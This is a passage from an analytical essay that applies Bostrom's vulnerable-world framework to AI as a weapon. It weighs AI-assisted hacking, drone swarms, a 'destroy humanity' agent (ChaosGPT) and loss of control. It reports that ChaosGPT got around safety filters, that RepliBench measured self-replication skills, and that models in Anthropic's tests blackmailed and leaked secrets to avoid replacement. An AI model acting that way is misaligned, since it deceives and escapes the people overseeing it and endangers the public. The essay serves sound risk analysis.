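| Bybit theft | $1.46 billion | 0.001% |
| Binance theft | $6.3 billion | 0.005% |
| NotPetya | About $10 billion | 0.008% |
| An imagined attack costing $500 billion | $500 billion | 0.4% |
| Bostrom's bar | Over $60 trillion a year for more than ten years | Over 50% |

The imagined attack represents the gloomier views of Mythos, in which damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the newsletter post *5 Takes on Mythos*. Even that much damage would be less than a hundredth of what the bar requires in a single year. Reaching the bar would take about 6,000 attacks the size of NotPetya a year, or one every hour and a half, for a decade. In deaths, the bar is about 1.2 billion people, and no cyberattack has come anywhere near killing even a thousandth of that number.

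Past cyberattacks may have done much less damage than is possible, because most hackers have had reasons to hold back. Thieves need a working economy in which to spend what they steal, spies want the networks they watch to keep running, and states that could do more fear retaliation. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual has none of these reasons, but until recently few of its members could have run a large cyberattack.

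To devastate civilization, a cyberattack would have to meet several conditions at once, including reaching most of the world's large economies at about the same time. Shared software makes this conceivable, since a vast number of machines share any flaw in a common operating system. A way to break encryption that everybody relies on would also make it conceivable, and AI has begun to make discoveries in that area. But machines run different versions of the same software with different protections, so an exploit that works on one may fail on another.

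The attack would also have to stop services that people need to live. Losing office files is expensive, but losing electricity for months could interrupt supplies of water, food and medicine. The Cooling Tower result matters for this reason, even though nobody was defending the simulated plant.

The damage would also have to last. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Companies can reinstall software from backups in days or weeks. A ten-year depression would require either the physical destruction of equipment that factories can't quickly replace, or AI agents that keep breaking systems faster than people repair them. The second possibility is newer. Human hackers get tired or arrested, but copies of an agent could in principle continue for as long as a person or an AI pays for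 the computers.

Finally, people would have to be unable to disconnect machines and run them manually. Today they often can, at great cost. This will get harder as companies automate more and keep fewer workers who know how to do it.

No published evidence shows that an attacker could meet even one of these conditions on a world scale. A hacker might also cause mass death by triggering another weapon, for instance by tricking a nuclear-armed state into launching its missiles. But then the missiles would be the weapon, and AI would have made them easier to use.

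### Defenders have the same models

Defenders can use AI to find a flaw before attackers do, and they can send the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, claimed the leading models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Hugging Face detected and analyzed July's intrusion largely with its own AI. The Five Eyes agencies recommend AI for finding flaws and spotting unusual behavior, and Schneier thinks that any solution will involve it.

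Vulnerabilities are also easier to fix in software than in biology. A vaccine takes months to make and someone has to inject each person, whereas an update can go out overnight.

Updates protect only the people who install them. The system that Google discovered uses each update to work out how to attack everyone who has not installed it. After the makers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, though most did not work. Google also counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew about them. The monthly average was eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but it seems unlikely to mean that defenders are winning.

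The balance probably differs from target to target. A large technology company with AI scanners and staff who install updates the same day may end up safer than it was before Mythos. A small hospital or a water utility with twenty-year-old equipment may be unable to update it without shutting it down. Epoch AI expects that if everyone had abilities like Mythos's, organizations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. The weakest targets, some of which supply water and power, are the least able to do this.

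### A weapon, but a weak one so far

Hacking provides the strongest evidence so far that AI can be a weapon itself. In the attack that Google described, AI chose the flaw, wrote the exploit and broke in, using only ordinary computers. People can already download some of the frameworks and models they would need for such an attack. AI also makes hacking easier by teaching and equipping people who would otherwise have failed. The two roles differ in how much AI helps with the same crime, and the share of reported attacks that AI carries out mostly on its own is growing.

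Hacking lacks the destructive power of a black ball. In Bostrom's terms, it resembles very easy bombs that each damage a building, while even bombs that each destroy a city would have to go off in the hundreds to count as a black ball. On present evidence, hacking is a gray ball, and probably a damaging one. That judgment would need revising if an open-weight model could reliably shut down well-defended power or water systems, because anyone could then use it to attack those systems in many countries at once.

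## Can AI itself be a weapon of mass destruction that many people could use?

Hacking agents are widely available, but no cyberattack has killed people on anything like the scale Bostrom has in mind. Three other cases could be deadlier: armed drones that choose their own targets, an agent that someone releases to cause destruction, and an AI that escapes everyone's control. How well each fits the idea of AI as a weapon in itself depends on what does the killing, what else an attacker needs, how many people could get it, and how much harm one use could do.

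### Armed drones that choose their own targets

In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed a United Nations meeting *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which swarms of small drones find and kill people by themselves. In the film, the drones' manufacturer boasts that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city. In a 2020 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued that real swarms of armed drones that move, pick targets and work together without human control should count as weapons of mass destruction.

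Kallenborn mainly argues that the harm has no fixed upper limit, because anyone who can coordinate a hundred drones can add more. The chip company Intel flew 100 at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. He also argues that a large swarm can't avoid killing civilians. People can't supervise thousands of drones, so the drones have to choose targets themselves, and telling a rifle from a rake or a fighting soldier from a wounded one may take nearly human intelligence. Such mistakes matter a great deal under the laws of war, but they would hardly bother someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, so whether swarms are a black ball depends on their scale.

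The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* explains why autonomous weapons might be easy to use on a large scale. An army that buys twice as many guns has to recruit twice as many soldiers to fire them, but the owner of autonomous drones only has to buy more drones. If that is right, a mass murderer would no longer need many accomplices.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, has estimated what such an attack would cost. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke summarize his figures in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe. A mass-produced drone might cost $100. If delivery doubled that and half the drones failed, each death would cost $400, and an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The table below applies his assumptions to larger attacks. Its last column uses the five million drones that Ukrainian manufacturers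 may have produced in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates*.

| Deaths | Drones needed | Cost | Time to build at Ukraine's 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | About two weeks |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | About five months |
| 1.2 billion (Bostrom's bar) | 2.4 billion | $480 billion | 480 years |

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions, and they thought drone swarms were unlikely to cause one soon. They relied partly on a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would purchase only 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. But in a single year of the war in Ukraine, the country's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million "first-person-view" drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Factory capacity would therefore no longer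 stop a determined state from attempting an attack that kills a million people. Bostrom's threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, and nobody could build enough drones to kill that many people.

Many attackers could share the work, as in Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario. But if 8,000 people each launched an attack, each would have to kill 150,000 people. On Aguirre's assumptions, each attacker would need 300,000 drones and $60 million. Few members of the apocalyptic residual have that much money.

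Aguirre's estimate of the cost per death is probably also too low. Attack drones now cost a few hundred dollars each, but most can't find and attack targets by themselves. Choussat (2026), in an essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, reports that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets. Ukraine's 2.4 million drones plainly killed fewer than the 1.2 million people that a success rate of one in two would imply.

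Battlefield results may not show what would happen in a city, though. Soldiers have jammers, nets and shelter, and Choussat argues that civilians would be much easier to kill. A drone that attacks anyone it finds doesn't need to see through camouflage or avoid its own side. He thinks the technology already exists or nearly does, and that ethics and more pressing military needs hold states back more than engineering does. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a critic of Aguirre noted that nobody seemed to be developing such drones openly three years after the film came out, and took this as a sign that they were not so easy to make or so useful. Both explanations fit the facts, but only Choussat's allows for a sudden change if a government decides it wants the weapon.

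Choussat expects rogue states to gain the most, because the great powers already have nuclear weapons. North Korea's nuclear warheads cost an estimated $18 million to $53 million each, according to Maas and colleagues, so a swarm that could kill 100,000 people might cost about as much as one warhead, and the swarm would need no plutonium or enriched uranium. But in a longer study, Kallenborn concluded that swarms would probably be a poor strategic deterrent, even though they could cause mass casualties.

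### What armed groups have done with drones

Small groups have taken up drones quickly. In September 2023 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in West Africa, dropped two homemade bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia in Mali, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 the group had carried out 187 drone attacks, as Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. Attacks by Malian separatists bring the total to 235 in four countries. The separatists' spokesman said Ukrainians had trained them in a 30-day course, and they launched their first one-way attack drones about ten months later. The insurgents now threaten aircraft, fuel depots and gold mines with weapons that cost a few hundred dollars.

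The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025. That number includes national militaries as well as rebels and criminals, so it overstates how far drones have spread among private groups. It also doesn't measure the use of AI, because people pilot most of these drones. Choussat writes that even in Ukraine, AI usually takes over only for the last part of the flight.

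The largest operations also fall far short of the swarms Kallenborn describes. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on October 7, 2023 (Paterson and Khalil, 2026, *The ungoverned sky*), but they supported a ground assault. In its "Spider Web" operation, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with more than 100 drones smuggled in by truck. The Cipher Brief reports that the operation depended heavily on human direction, and quotes an analyst who says the elements of a true swarm have not yet come together. The hardest part is getting drones to adapt as a group when conditions change.

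Individual drones are further along. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone, which the country's armed forces approved in 2023, can recognize 64 categories of Russian equipment and attack by itself after losing its radio link. Vision of Humanity's *Record conflicts drive peace to historic low as AI warfare surges* reports that autonomous systems in Ukraine now engage targets without a human operator. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warns that AI may take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

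Whether terrorists can copy this is less clear. Paterson and Khalil think developing autonomous navigation takes advanced coding skill, testing facilities and specialist knowledge, which few domestic extremists have. An article in War on the Rocks argues that terrorists could manage with simple open models, because they can accept much less accurate targeting than an army. AI agents are now good at writing code, so the coding barrier will probably fall before the need for testing does. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon*, terrorist drone use has tended to change in bursts between long stable periods. A quiet decade would therefore be weak evidence that the next one will be quiet.

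Explosives, transport and secrecy are likely to remain obstacles for longer. In November 2025 police in Queensland, Australia, arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material and a single bomb mounted on a drone. Paterson and Khalil list several other plots that police stopped, including in Belgium, Arizona and Tennessee. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, repeat Aguirre's claim that swarms would be harder to detect than most other weapons of mass destruction. That may be true of a shipping container already filled with armed drones, but it is much less plausible for a private group that still has to buy 200,000 drones and enough explosive to arm them. Maas and colleagues doubt that terrorists could prepare anything so large unnoticed.

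So far armed groups seem to have benefited from AI more as a source of advice than as a weapon. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told Cambridge University researchers that they had asked AI systems how to use captured weapons, plan raids and improve the explosives on their drones. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* says that one faction learned from AI-assisted analysis to fight in smaller, better-coordinated units. These examples fit the view that AI makes other weapons easier to use, though the insurgency was already deadly without it. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, likewise expects AI to change terrorism gradually, by making propaganda, recruitment and planning easier.

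START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of one of Kallenborn's talks, compares the potential of drone swarms with that of chemical weapons, biological weapons that don't spread from person to person, and perhaps small nuclear bombs. If that comparison is right, swarms most resemble Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, in which a well-organized group could destroy part of a city but civilization would probably survive. Drones can't reproduce, so killing more people takes more hardware. A swarm could kill far more people by releasing a contagious pathogen, but the drones would then only be the delivery system for a biological weapon.

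### An agent told to destroy humanity

An agent that exists only as software needs no airframes or explosives, and anyone can copy it. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project got around the model's safety filters, connected it to software that let it act on its own, and instructed it to "destroy humanity". The resulting agent, ChaosGPT, gathered information on nuclear weapons and posted tweets meant to influence people. It failed because it couldn't carry out long plans, break into computers, or survive and spread.

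*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats ChaosGPT as a warning. An agent can pursue a goal without a person directing each step, and someone can give it a terrible goal. If many people have access to a powerful agent, one person doing this could be enough to cause mass destruction. An agent released without restraints might also cause mass destruction while pursuing a goal that doesn't call for harming anybody.

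Hendrycks and colleagues list several groups who might release such an agent. Some people would want revenge after losing their work to automation. Others believe that AI should succeed humanity, and still others may come to love a chatbot and demand its freedom. The paper also says that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3 percent of the population, which would be 240 million people. That is 30,000 times Bostrom's rough figure for the apocalyptic residual, but hardly any of those people commit mass murder, so it is a poor guide to how many would try to end civilization. Arguing in a lecture that AI should succeed humanity is also very different from releasing a dangerous agent. The argument about freeing a chatbot is stronger than it looks, because it means that people with kind motives might also release an agent.

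Such an attacker would need only an open-weight model without safeguards, some rented computers and a sentence of instructions to start, so in principle this is the most accessible of the three weapons. By the bottleneck test it is almost purely a weapon. But software can't kill anybody directly. The agent would have to sabotage machines that people depend on, persuade or pay people to act for it, or obtain another weapon, for example by hiring a laboratory to grow a virus.

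How dangerous this is depends on how long an agent can work without help. In March 2025 METR estimated that the best model then available could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It found that the length of tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. Since then, Mythos Preview has sometimes finished a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

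A campaign against humanity would take far longer than 20 hours. If a plan had ten stages and an agent had an even chance of completing each, it would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. This calculation understates the risk when stages can fail unnoticed, because an agent can retry a failed stage and thousands of copies can each make an attempt. It is more realistic when a failure, such as a botched break-in at a power company, alerts defenders, who will be ready for the next attempt.

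The agent must also keep itself running, which means getting computers and the money to pay for them, and surviving when people start shutting down its copies. In 2025, the AI Security Institute tested the skills this requires with a set of tasks called RepliBench. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. Models still struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require and to set up copies that would last. Models have improved so much since then that these failures are weak evidence of what agents in late 2026 can't do.

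Real incidents are more recent but show less about whether an agent could survive on its own. People built and ran the system behind the fully automated attack that Google reported in November 2026, and OpenAI was running the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July. Neither agent had to earn money to keep running. An agent that did would have to hide from cloud companies, banks and the police, all of whom could use AI to look for it. If it ran on an open-weight model, they would usually have models several months more advanced.

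Almost anyone today could try to release a destructive AI agent. It would probably cause about as much harm as a serious cyberattack, and almost nobody could devastate civilization this way. The harm could grow quickly, because each improvement in AI's general ability makes the same one-sentence instruction more dangerous without requiring more from the attacker.

### An AI that nobody controls

A developer could also lose control of an AI without wanting to hurt anyone. A company might train a system to run its business or do research, and the system might pursue that goal in ways nobody intended and resist correction. If it then caused harm, nobody would have used it as a weapon. This could happen even if few people had access to such systems, because one well-meaning developer would be enough.

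With an ordinary weapon, the number of attackers depends on how many people can get it and how many of those people want to kill. If Bostrom is right that about one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, then almost certainly none of the directors of five AI companies do. But a company could lose control of a dangerous system without anyone there wanting to kill. If each of the five had an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent.

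Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the safety organization Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of loss of control, so they sorted scenarios from earlier writing by how severe the harm was and how hard it would be to stop. In the mildest cases, which they call "deviation", an AI causes some harm but people can contain it fairly easily. In "bounded loss of control", the damage is great and people can contain it only with difficulty. "Strict loss of control" covers only permanent and maximally severe outcomes, such as human extinction. An event that met Bostrom's threshold but left survivors in charge would therefore count as bounded loss of control.

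Stix and colleagues argue that society will very probably face a threat of this kind eventually. They expect AI to become more capable, and they expect companies and governments to have strong reasons to give it wider access to money, computers and important services. At some point AI systems could have enough access and ability to cause a disaster. The trigger might be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or a malfunction. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could guarantee in advance that a complex system would never malfunction.

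That last step is persuasive, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because almost anything with a small yearly chance happens eventually, and a threat may turn out to be small or easy to contain. Stix and colleagues give no probability for any scenario. Airliners and power stations malfunction without devastating civilization because engineers limit what a single failure can affect. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that AI developers give a system only the access its task requires, test what happens when it fails, and prepare an emergency response.

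There is some direct evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies. In at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to harmful behavior, such as blackmail and leaking secrets, when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve a goal. The Hugging Face break-in a year later was more serious because an agent that OpenAI was only testing harmed a real company.

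Skeptics can reasonably reply that neither case comes close to catastrophe. Anthropic designed its scenarios to leave the models few good options, and said it had not seen such behavior in real use. Hugging Face caught the intrusion, and nothing suggests that the agent went on to spread or defend itself. The intrusion looks like a deviation on Apollo's scale. An escaped system would also face most of the same obstacles as an agent released on purpose. It would need computers, money and a way to act on the physical world, and people could cut off its power if they found it in time.

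But these obstacles offer less protection against a system that its owner already trusts. A released agent has to steal access to a power grid, whereas a company might give an AI that access because it runs the grid well. A system at a leading laboratory would also start with far more computing power than an individual could rent, and it might be more capable than any model available to defenders. Current evidence supports treating a catastrophic loss of control as possible, but today's models are not known to be able to cause one. Of the three cases, this one could do the most harm, and the fewest people could bring it about.

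### Cheap to run, expensive to build

The number is small because building a leading model costs far more than running one. In 2025, renting a server with eight data-center chips, enough to run many of the largest open-weight models, cost roughly $15 to $30 an hour, or about $130,000 to $260,000 for a full year. One server can run many copies of a model at once. Smaller models run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

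Training a leading model costs thousands of times as much. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of chips and energy for the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027, not counting salaries and earlier experiments. Only a few companies and governments can spend so much. If an AI has to be better than every existing model before it can escape human control, only they could create it, and regulators could plausibly inspect them all.

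That protection disappears immediately if a developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them, because others then need only enough money to run the model. Cheaper training would remove the protection more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, which was better than the original GPT-4 on many tests, used about $5.6 million worth of rented computing time. The two figures may not cover the same expenses, so the real fall in cost was probably smaller than the difference between them, but still large.

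Although the most advanced model costs more to train each year, matching the previous year's model costs less. The image classifier described earlier became about 200 times cheaper to train in four years, or 3.8 times cheaper each year. If language models followed the same path, a system that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $71 million to reproduce in 2029 and $5 million in 2031. A rich sect or criminal gang could afford that. It would still need skilled engineers and advanced chips, but AI may do much of the engineering by then, which would leave chips as the main thing for governments to control.

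If five builders each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing control, the chance that at least one will is about 5 percent per year. With 500 equally careful builders, it is above 99 percent. Some of the 500 would probably be less careful, and one might want a disaster. The danger would then have much in common with "easy nukes", even though it began with a few well-meaning companies.

The leading companies' head start could offset some of this, as it may with hacking tools. By the time a small group can afford to build the 2027 system, those companies should have much stronger systems that might be able to find and stop it. That would help much less if the escaped AI could make a pathogen.

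## What counts as drawing a black ball on each reading?

In the "easy nukes" story, the black ball is a single discovery, Szilard's finding that glass, metal and a battery can set off a nuclear explosion. If an AI model helped somebody make a deadly virus, it would be harder to say which invention was the black ball. Different people would have invented or discovered the model and the virus, perhaps decades apart, and civilization might have survived either one without the other.

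### One technology or several

Bostrom's wording allows more than one answer. In the hypothesis, he writes that "a set of capabilities" will at some point make devastation extremely likely. But he defines a Type-1 vulnerability, the easy-destruction kind, as "some technology" that is very destructive and very easy to use. The two phrases differ only if a catastrophe needs more than one invention.

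Suppose a virus could kill a billion people, but only 200 specialists know how to make it, and almost certainly none of them wants to. A company then publishes a model that can coach any of 20 million science graduates through making it. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about 20 of those graduates do. The virus was a gray ball before the model came out, and the model would also have been survivable if no such virus could exist.

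On the threshold-lowering reading, the black ball is the combination of the two. "A set of capabilities" describes it exactly. The Type-1 definition also fits if stretched a little, because Bostrom counts procedures and techniques as technologies, which would include a reliable procedure for making the virus with the model's help. His own example is also a combination, in which glass, metal and batteries are all white balls until Szilard thinks of the fatal arrangement.

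This stretching is a problem because the list of ingredients soon includes many innocent things. Our imaginary graduate also needs electricity and a refrigerator, which nobody would call black balls. It is more useful to ask which ingredient people could remove or restrict without giving up too much. In "easy nukes" there isn't one, since glass and metal are everywhere. In the virus case there may be several, including the model, the supply of made-to-order DNA and the published genetic sequence, and the best one to restrict need not be the most recent invention.

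### How a gray ball darkens

In the urn image, each ball has a fixed color, but some of Bostrom's examples are technologies whose danger depends on later inventions. He wants to discourage research on laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Any method that needed less energy or a smaller plant would make it easier to produce material for a bomb, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that. The lasers would add to the danger of nuclear weapons, an existing technology, rather than kill anyone directly, so in the urn image they would turn an old gray ball a darker gray.

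Nuclear weapons could also become more dangerous without becoming easier to make. During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes the submarines easy to track. Each side would then have a strong reason to attack before the other did, even though the bombs would be no more powerful or common. In a note, he cites research finding that better sensors, data processing, AI and drones are already threatening to undermine deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

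If AI made nuclear weapons more dangerous in this way, it would create a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), which would not involve amateurs. The threshold-lowering reading therefore covers only some of the ways AI could make an older weapon more dangerous.

Bostrom's image of some balls tied together with strings fits a model that quickly leads to new discoveries. It fits less naturally when a model helps people grow a virus that scientists have known about for fifty years, because that ball is already out of the urn, and the new ball, the model, changes its color.

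A general model can both make other weapons easier to use and be an easy weapon itself, so it is very hard to judge whether it is a black ball when it first appears. Its developer would have to consider every dangerous technology it might make easier to use, including some that nobody has invented yet, which is a much more complicated question than a nuclear physicist faced about the bomb in 1945.

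### One system, with or without a user

On the direct-weapon reading, the black ball is a single technology, and it fits the Type-1 definition as written. An AI agent that millions of people could run, and that could shut down power and water across most of the world, would be a black ball even if nobody had ever discovered a dangerous virus or built a bomb.

The "single technology" is less clear. It might be one particular model or the knowledge of how to train models of that kind. The balls in Bostrom's urn represent ideas, discoveries and inventions, so the knowledge is the better candidate. If a company deletes a dangerous model, then, the technology still exists, and other developers can build an equivalent, perhaps within a year.

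An AI that nobody controls is a poor fit for Type-1, because a Type-1 catastrophe depends on malicious users, the "apocalyptic residual", and an uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe without them. Bostrom notes that Type-0, the accidental kind, could be seen as "the limiting case" of Type-1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people required is zero. But a disaster that nobody intended can be either Type-0 or Type-2a, depending on what the developers knew and why they went ahead.

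Bostrom explains the difference with two episodes from nuclear history. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 the scientists behind the Castle Bravo test predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. If the 1942 calculation had been wrong, the first nuclear test would have ended life on Earth.

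That sounds like the pure bad luck that Type-0 requires. Suppose instead that the calculation had shown a 1 percent chance of burning the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The leaders of the American project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Bostrom classifies that version as Type-2a, because rivalry would have pushed them into a gamble they would otherwise have declined.

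If a company loses control of an AI, the resulting disaster could be Type-0 or Type-2a. It is Type-0 if the company had good reason to think the system was safe and would have launched it even without competitors, and Type-2a if the company knew the risk was considerable and launched because a rival was close behind. Developers can hardly call the general risk hidden now that Amodei himself has called for outside experts to test for it. A disaster in the next few years therefore seems more likely to be Type-2a, although a company that takes the general risk seriously could still be honestly mistaken about a particular system.

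The label affects which remedies could work. In Bostrom's view, greater caution by the key developer could help against a Type-0 danger if less careful developers don't rush in afterward. It may not help much against Type-2a, where a rival can take the lead. It does almost nothing against Type-1, because thousands or millions of users make the decision and only a few have to choose badly.

### When the draw happens

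A dangerous model could count as drawn when its developer finishes training it, when somebody releases it, or when it becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to use. Bostrom dates the vulnerability in "easy nukes" from the discovery, although he allows that other black balls might be hard to use at first.

These remarks are consistent if the draw and the vulnerability can happen at different times. The draw happens when the discovery is made, and the vulnerability begins when enough people can use the discovery to make devastation extremely likely. In "easy nukes", both happen at once because everybody already has the materials, but with AI they could be years apart.

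Suppose a future model can coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus. When training ends, perhaps a few hundred employees can use it without safeguards. The company then sells access with filters, so millions of people use the model but few can get this kind of help. Some months later, another developer publishes an equivalent open-weight model, which anyone with the right hardware can run without filters. A year after that, a version runs on a home computer.

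On the threshold-lowering reading, the vulnerability might open at any of the later steps, or at none of them, because the beginner still needs a laboratory. The decisive event might have nothing to do with AI. If the last obstacle were the price of a DNA synthesis machine, a cheaper machine could open the vulnerability years after the model appeared. On the direct-weapon reading, the user needs only the model and some computers, so the publication of the model's parameters would come much closer to being the decisive event.

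Once several developers have similar models, no single company controls whether one is published. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of publishing such a model within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Bostrom and two colleagues call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people can each take a step alone, and they judge its merits differently, one of them will probably take it even if it is very unwise.

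People may also notice the danger too late. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing an article in *Science* and a blogger then explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The article might have looked harmless to its reviewers. He thinks that in an unfavorable case governments would have only hours or days to respond. Somebody could likewise discover a dangerous use for an open-weight model long after its release, when thousands of people already had copies.

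### Whether anyone can undo it

The world can stop being vulnerable even though nobody can put the ball back. Bostrom mentions that this could happen if someone develops an affordable defense or if civilization loses the ability to build the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

Bostrom points out that the world could remain vulnerable even after a collapse ended the production of nuclear bombs, because finished bombs could outlast the industry that made them. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model are like those bombs, except that anyone who has a copy can make more. If every government banned the training of new models, the existing copies would still work for as long as people had computers to run them on.

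A company can switch off a closed model in an afternoon, but the model's users would keep their notes and whatever they had learned. What they keep matters more on the threshold-lowering reading. A person who has learned to grow a virus no longer needs the model, whereas a person who was relying on an AI agent to attack power stations can't attack them once the agent stops running.

The combination also offers more places to intervene. Strict screening of DNA orders, or a good vaccine, could turn the virus gray again while the model remained in circulation. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection comes first or at least soon afterward. This is harder with a general model because each weapon needs its own protection. A vaccine against one virus doesn't protect against nerve gas, or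 even against most other viruses.

### Equal risk from two sources

A calculation shows how much depends on which reading is correct. Call an event a catastrophe if it meets Bostrom's bar for devastation. Suppose three existing technologies each cause catastrophes at a rate of 0.01 per year, for a combined rate of 0.03. If a rate *r* stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At the combined rate, that chance is 26 percent over ten years.

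In one possible future, a general AI model makes each of the three technologies five times as dangerous. In another, the model has no effect on their danger, but AI is itself a weapon with a rate of 0.15. The table leaves the older technologies out of the AI-weapon rows to keep the comparison simple. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Catastrophes per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
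| Three older technologies, no AI | 0.03 | 26% |
| The same three, each made five times as dangerous by a model | 0.15 | 78% |
| Model in use, one older technology made safe | 0.10 | 63% |
| Model withdrawn completely | 0.03 | 26% |
| One AI weapon | 0.15 | 78% |
| AI weapon made safe | 0 | 0% |

The total danger is 78 percent in both futures, so which reading is right doesn't matter to a forecaster who cares only about that number, but it does matter to a government deciding what to do. If AI is the weapon, one effective defense removes the whole 0.15. If AI has made three other weapons easier to use, one effective defense removes only a third of the danger, and the remaining two are together more than three times as dangerous as all three were before AI.

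Each of those defenses is still worth more than it used to be, because making one technology safe prevents 0.05 catastrophes per year with the model in use, compared with 0.01 without it.

Withdrawing the model lowers the rate by 0.12 per year, more than any single defense does, but only if nobody has kept a copy or learned anything useful. If what people had learned left each older technology twice as dangerous as it was originally, the rate would be 0.06 per year and the ten-year chance 45 percent. If the company withdrew the model completely after five years, the chance over the decade would be 59 percent, because most of the risk would come before the withdrawal.

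Bostrom argues that even a month can matter if a technology is dangerous until somebody develops a defense. In this example, each extra month with the model in use adds 0.12 ÷ 12, or 0.01, which is as much risk as one of the older technologies originally carried in a year. He writes that researchers who say somebody else will build the technology anyway tend to overlook this, and that their work would be a waste of time if it made no difference to when the technology arrived.

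AI can also help defenders. Let *d* be the fraction of the risk that remains after defenders have used AI to, for example, detect outbreaks and find software flaws. The rate with the model is then 0.03 × 5 × *d*. If AI-aided defense halves the risk, the rate is 0.075 and the ten-year chance is 53 percent. The defense has to remove four-fifths of the risk to cancel the harm. If it removes nine-tenths, the ten-year chance falls to 14 percent and the world is safer with the model than without it, so withdrawing the model would be a mistake.

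Defense is unlikely to work equally well against every technology. If AI gave perfect protection against two of the three technologies and none against the third, the rate would be 0.05 and the chance would be 39 percent, still higher than before the model existed. A developer could therefore truthfully claim great success in two fields even though its model had made the world more dangerous.

The example assumes that the rates stay constant, that catastrophes happen independently, and that the model affects all three technologies equally. The last assumption is false for nuclear bombs, since AI advice can't supply the materials. The calculation also treats the factor of five as known. If the true factor were equally likely to be one or nine, the average would still be five, but the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be about 60 percent instead of 78. Since one model affects all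 three technologies, misjudging the model would make the estimates for all three wrong.

Bostrom never says how soon devastation has to be "extremely likely". At a constant rate of 0.03, a catastrophe is 95 percent likely within a century, so if a century is soon enough, the world in this example was already vulnerable before AI arrived. AI shortens that to twenty years. Whether this counts as drawing a black ball, or only as drawing one sooner, depends on whether people would have used the other eighty years to protect themselves. Bostrom expects devastation "within a few years" in his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, which suggests that he has a fairly short period in mind.

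### When AI makes the discoveries

The dangerous technologies discussed so far are ones people already know about, but AI can also find new ones. Bostrom pictures a crowd of people reaching into the urn in search of gold and glory, and using AI to do research is like adding many more people to that crowd.

Faster research doesn't obviously make the world more dangerous, since it also produces vaccines and security updates sooner. If AI sped up everything equally, the same inventions would arrive in the same order over a shorter period. But people can't put protections in place as quickly as an AI can think of them, because factories have to make the vaccines and companies have to replace old equipment.

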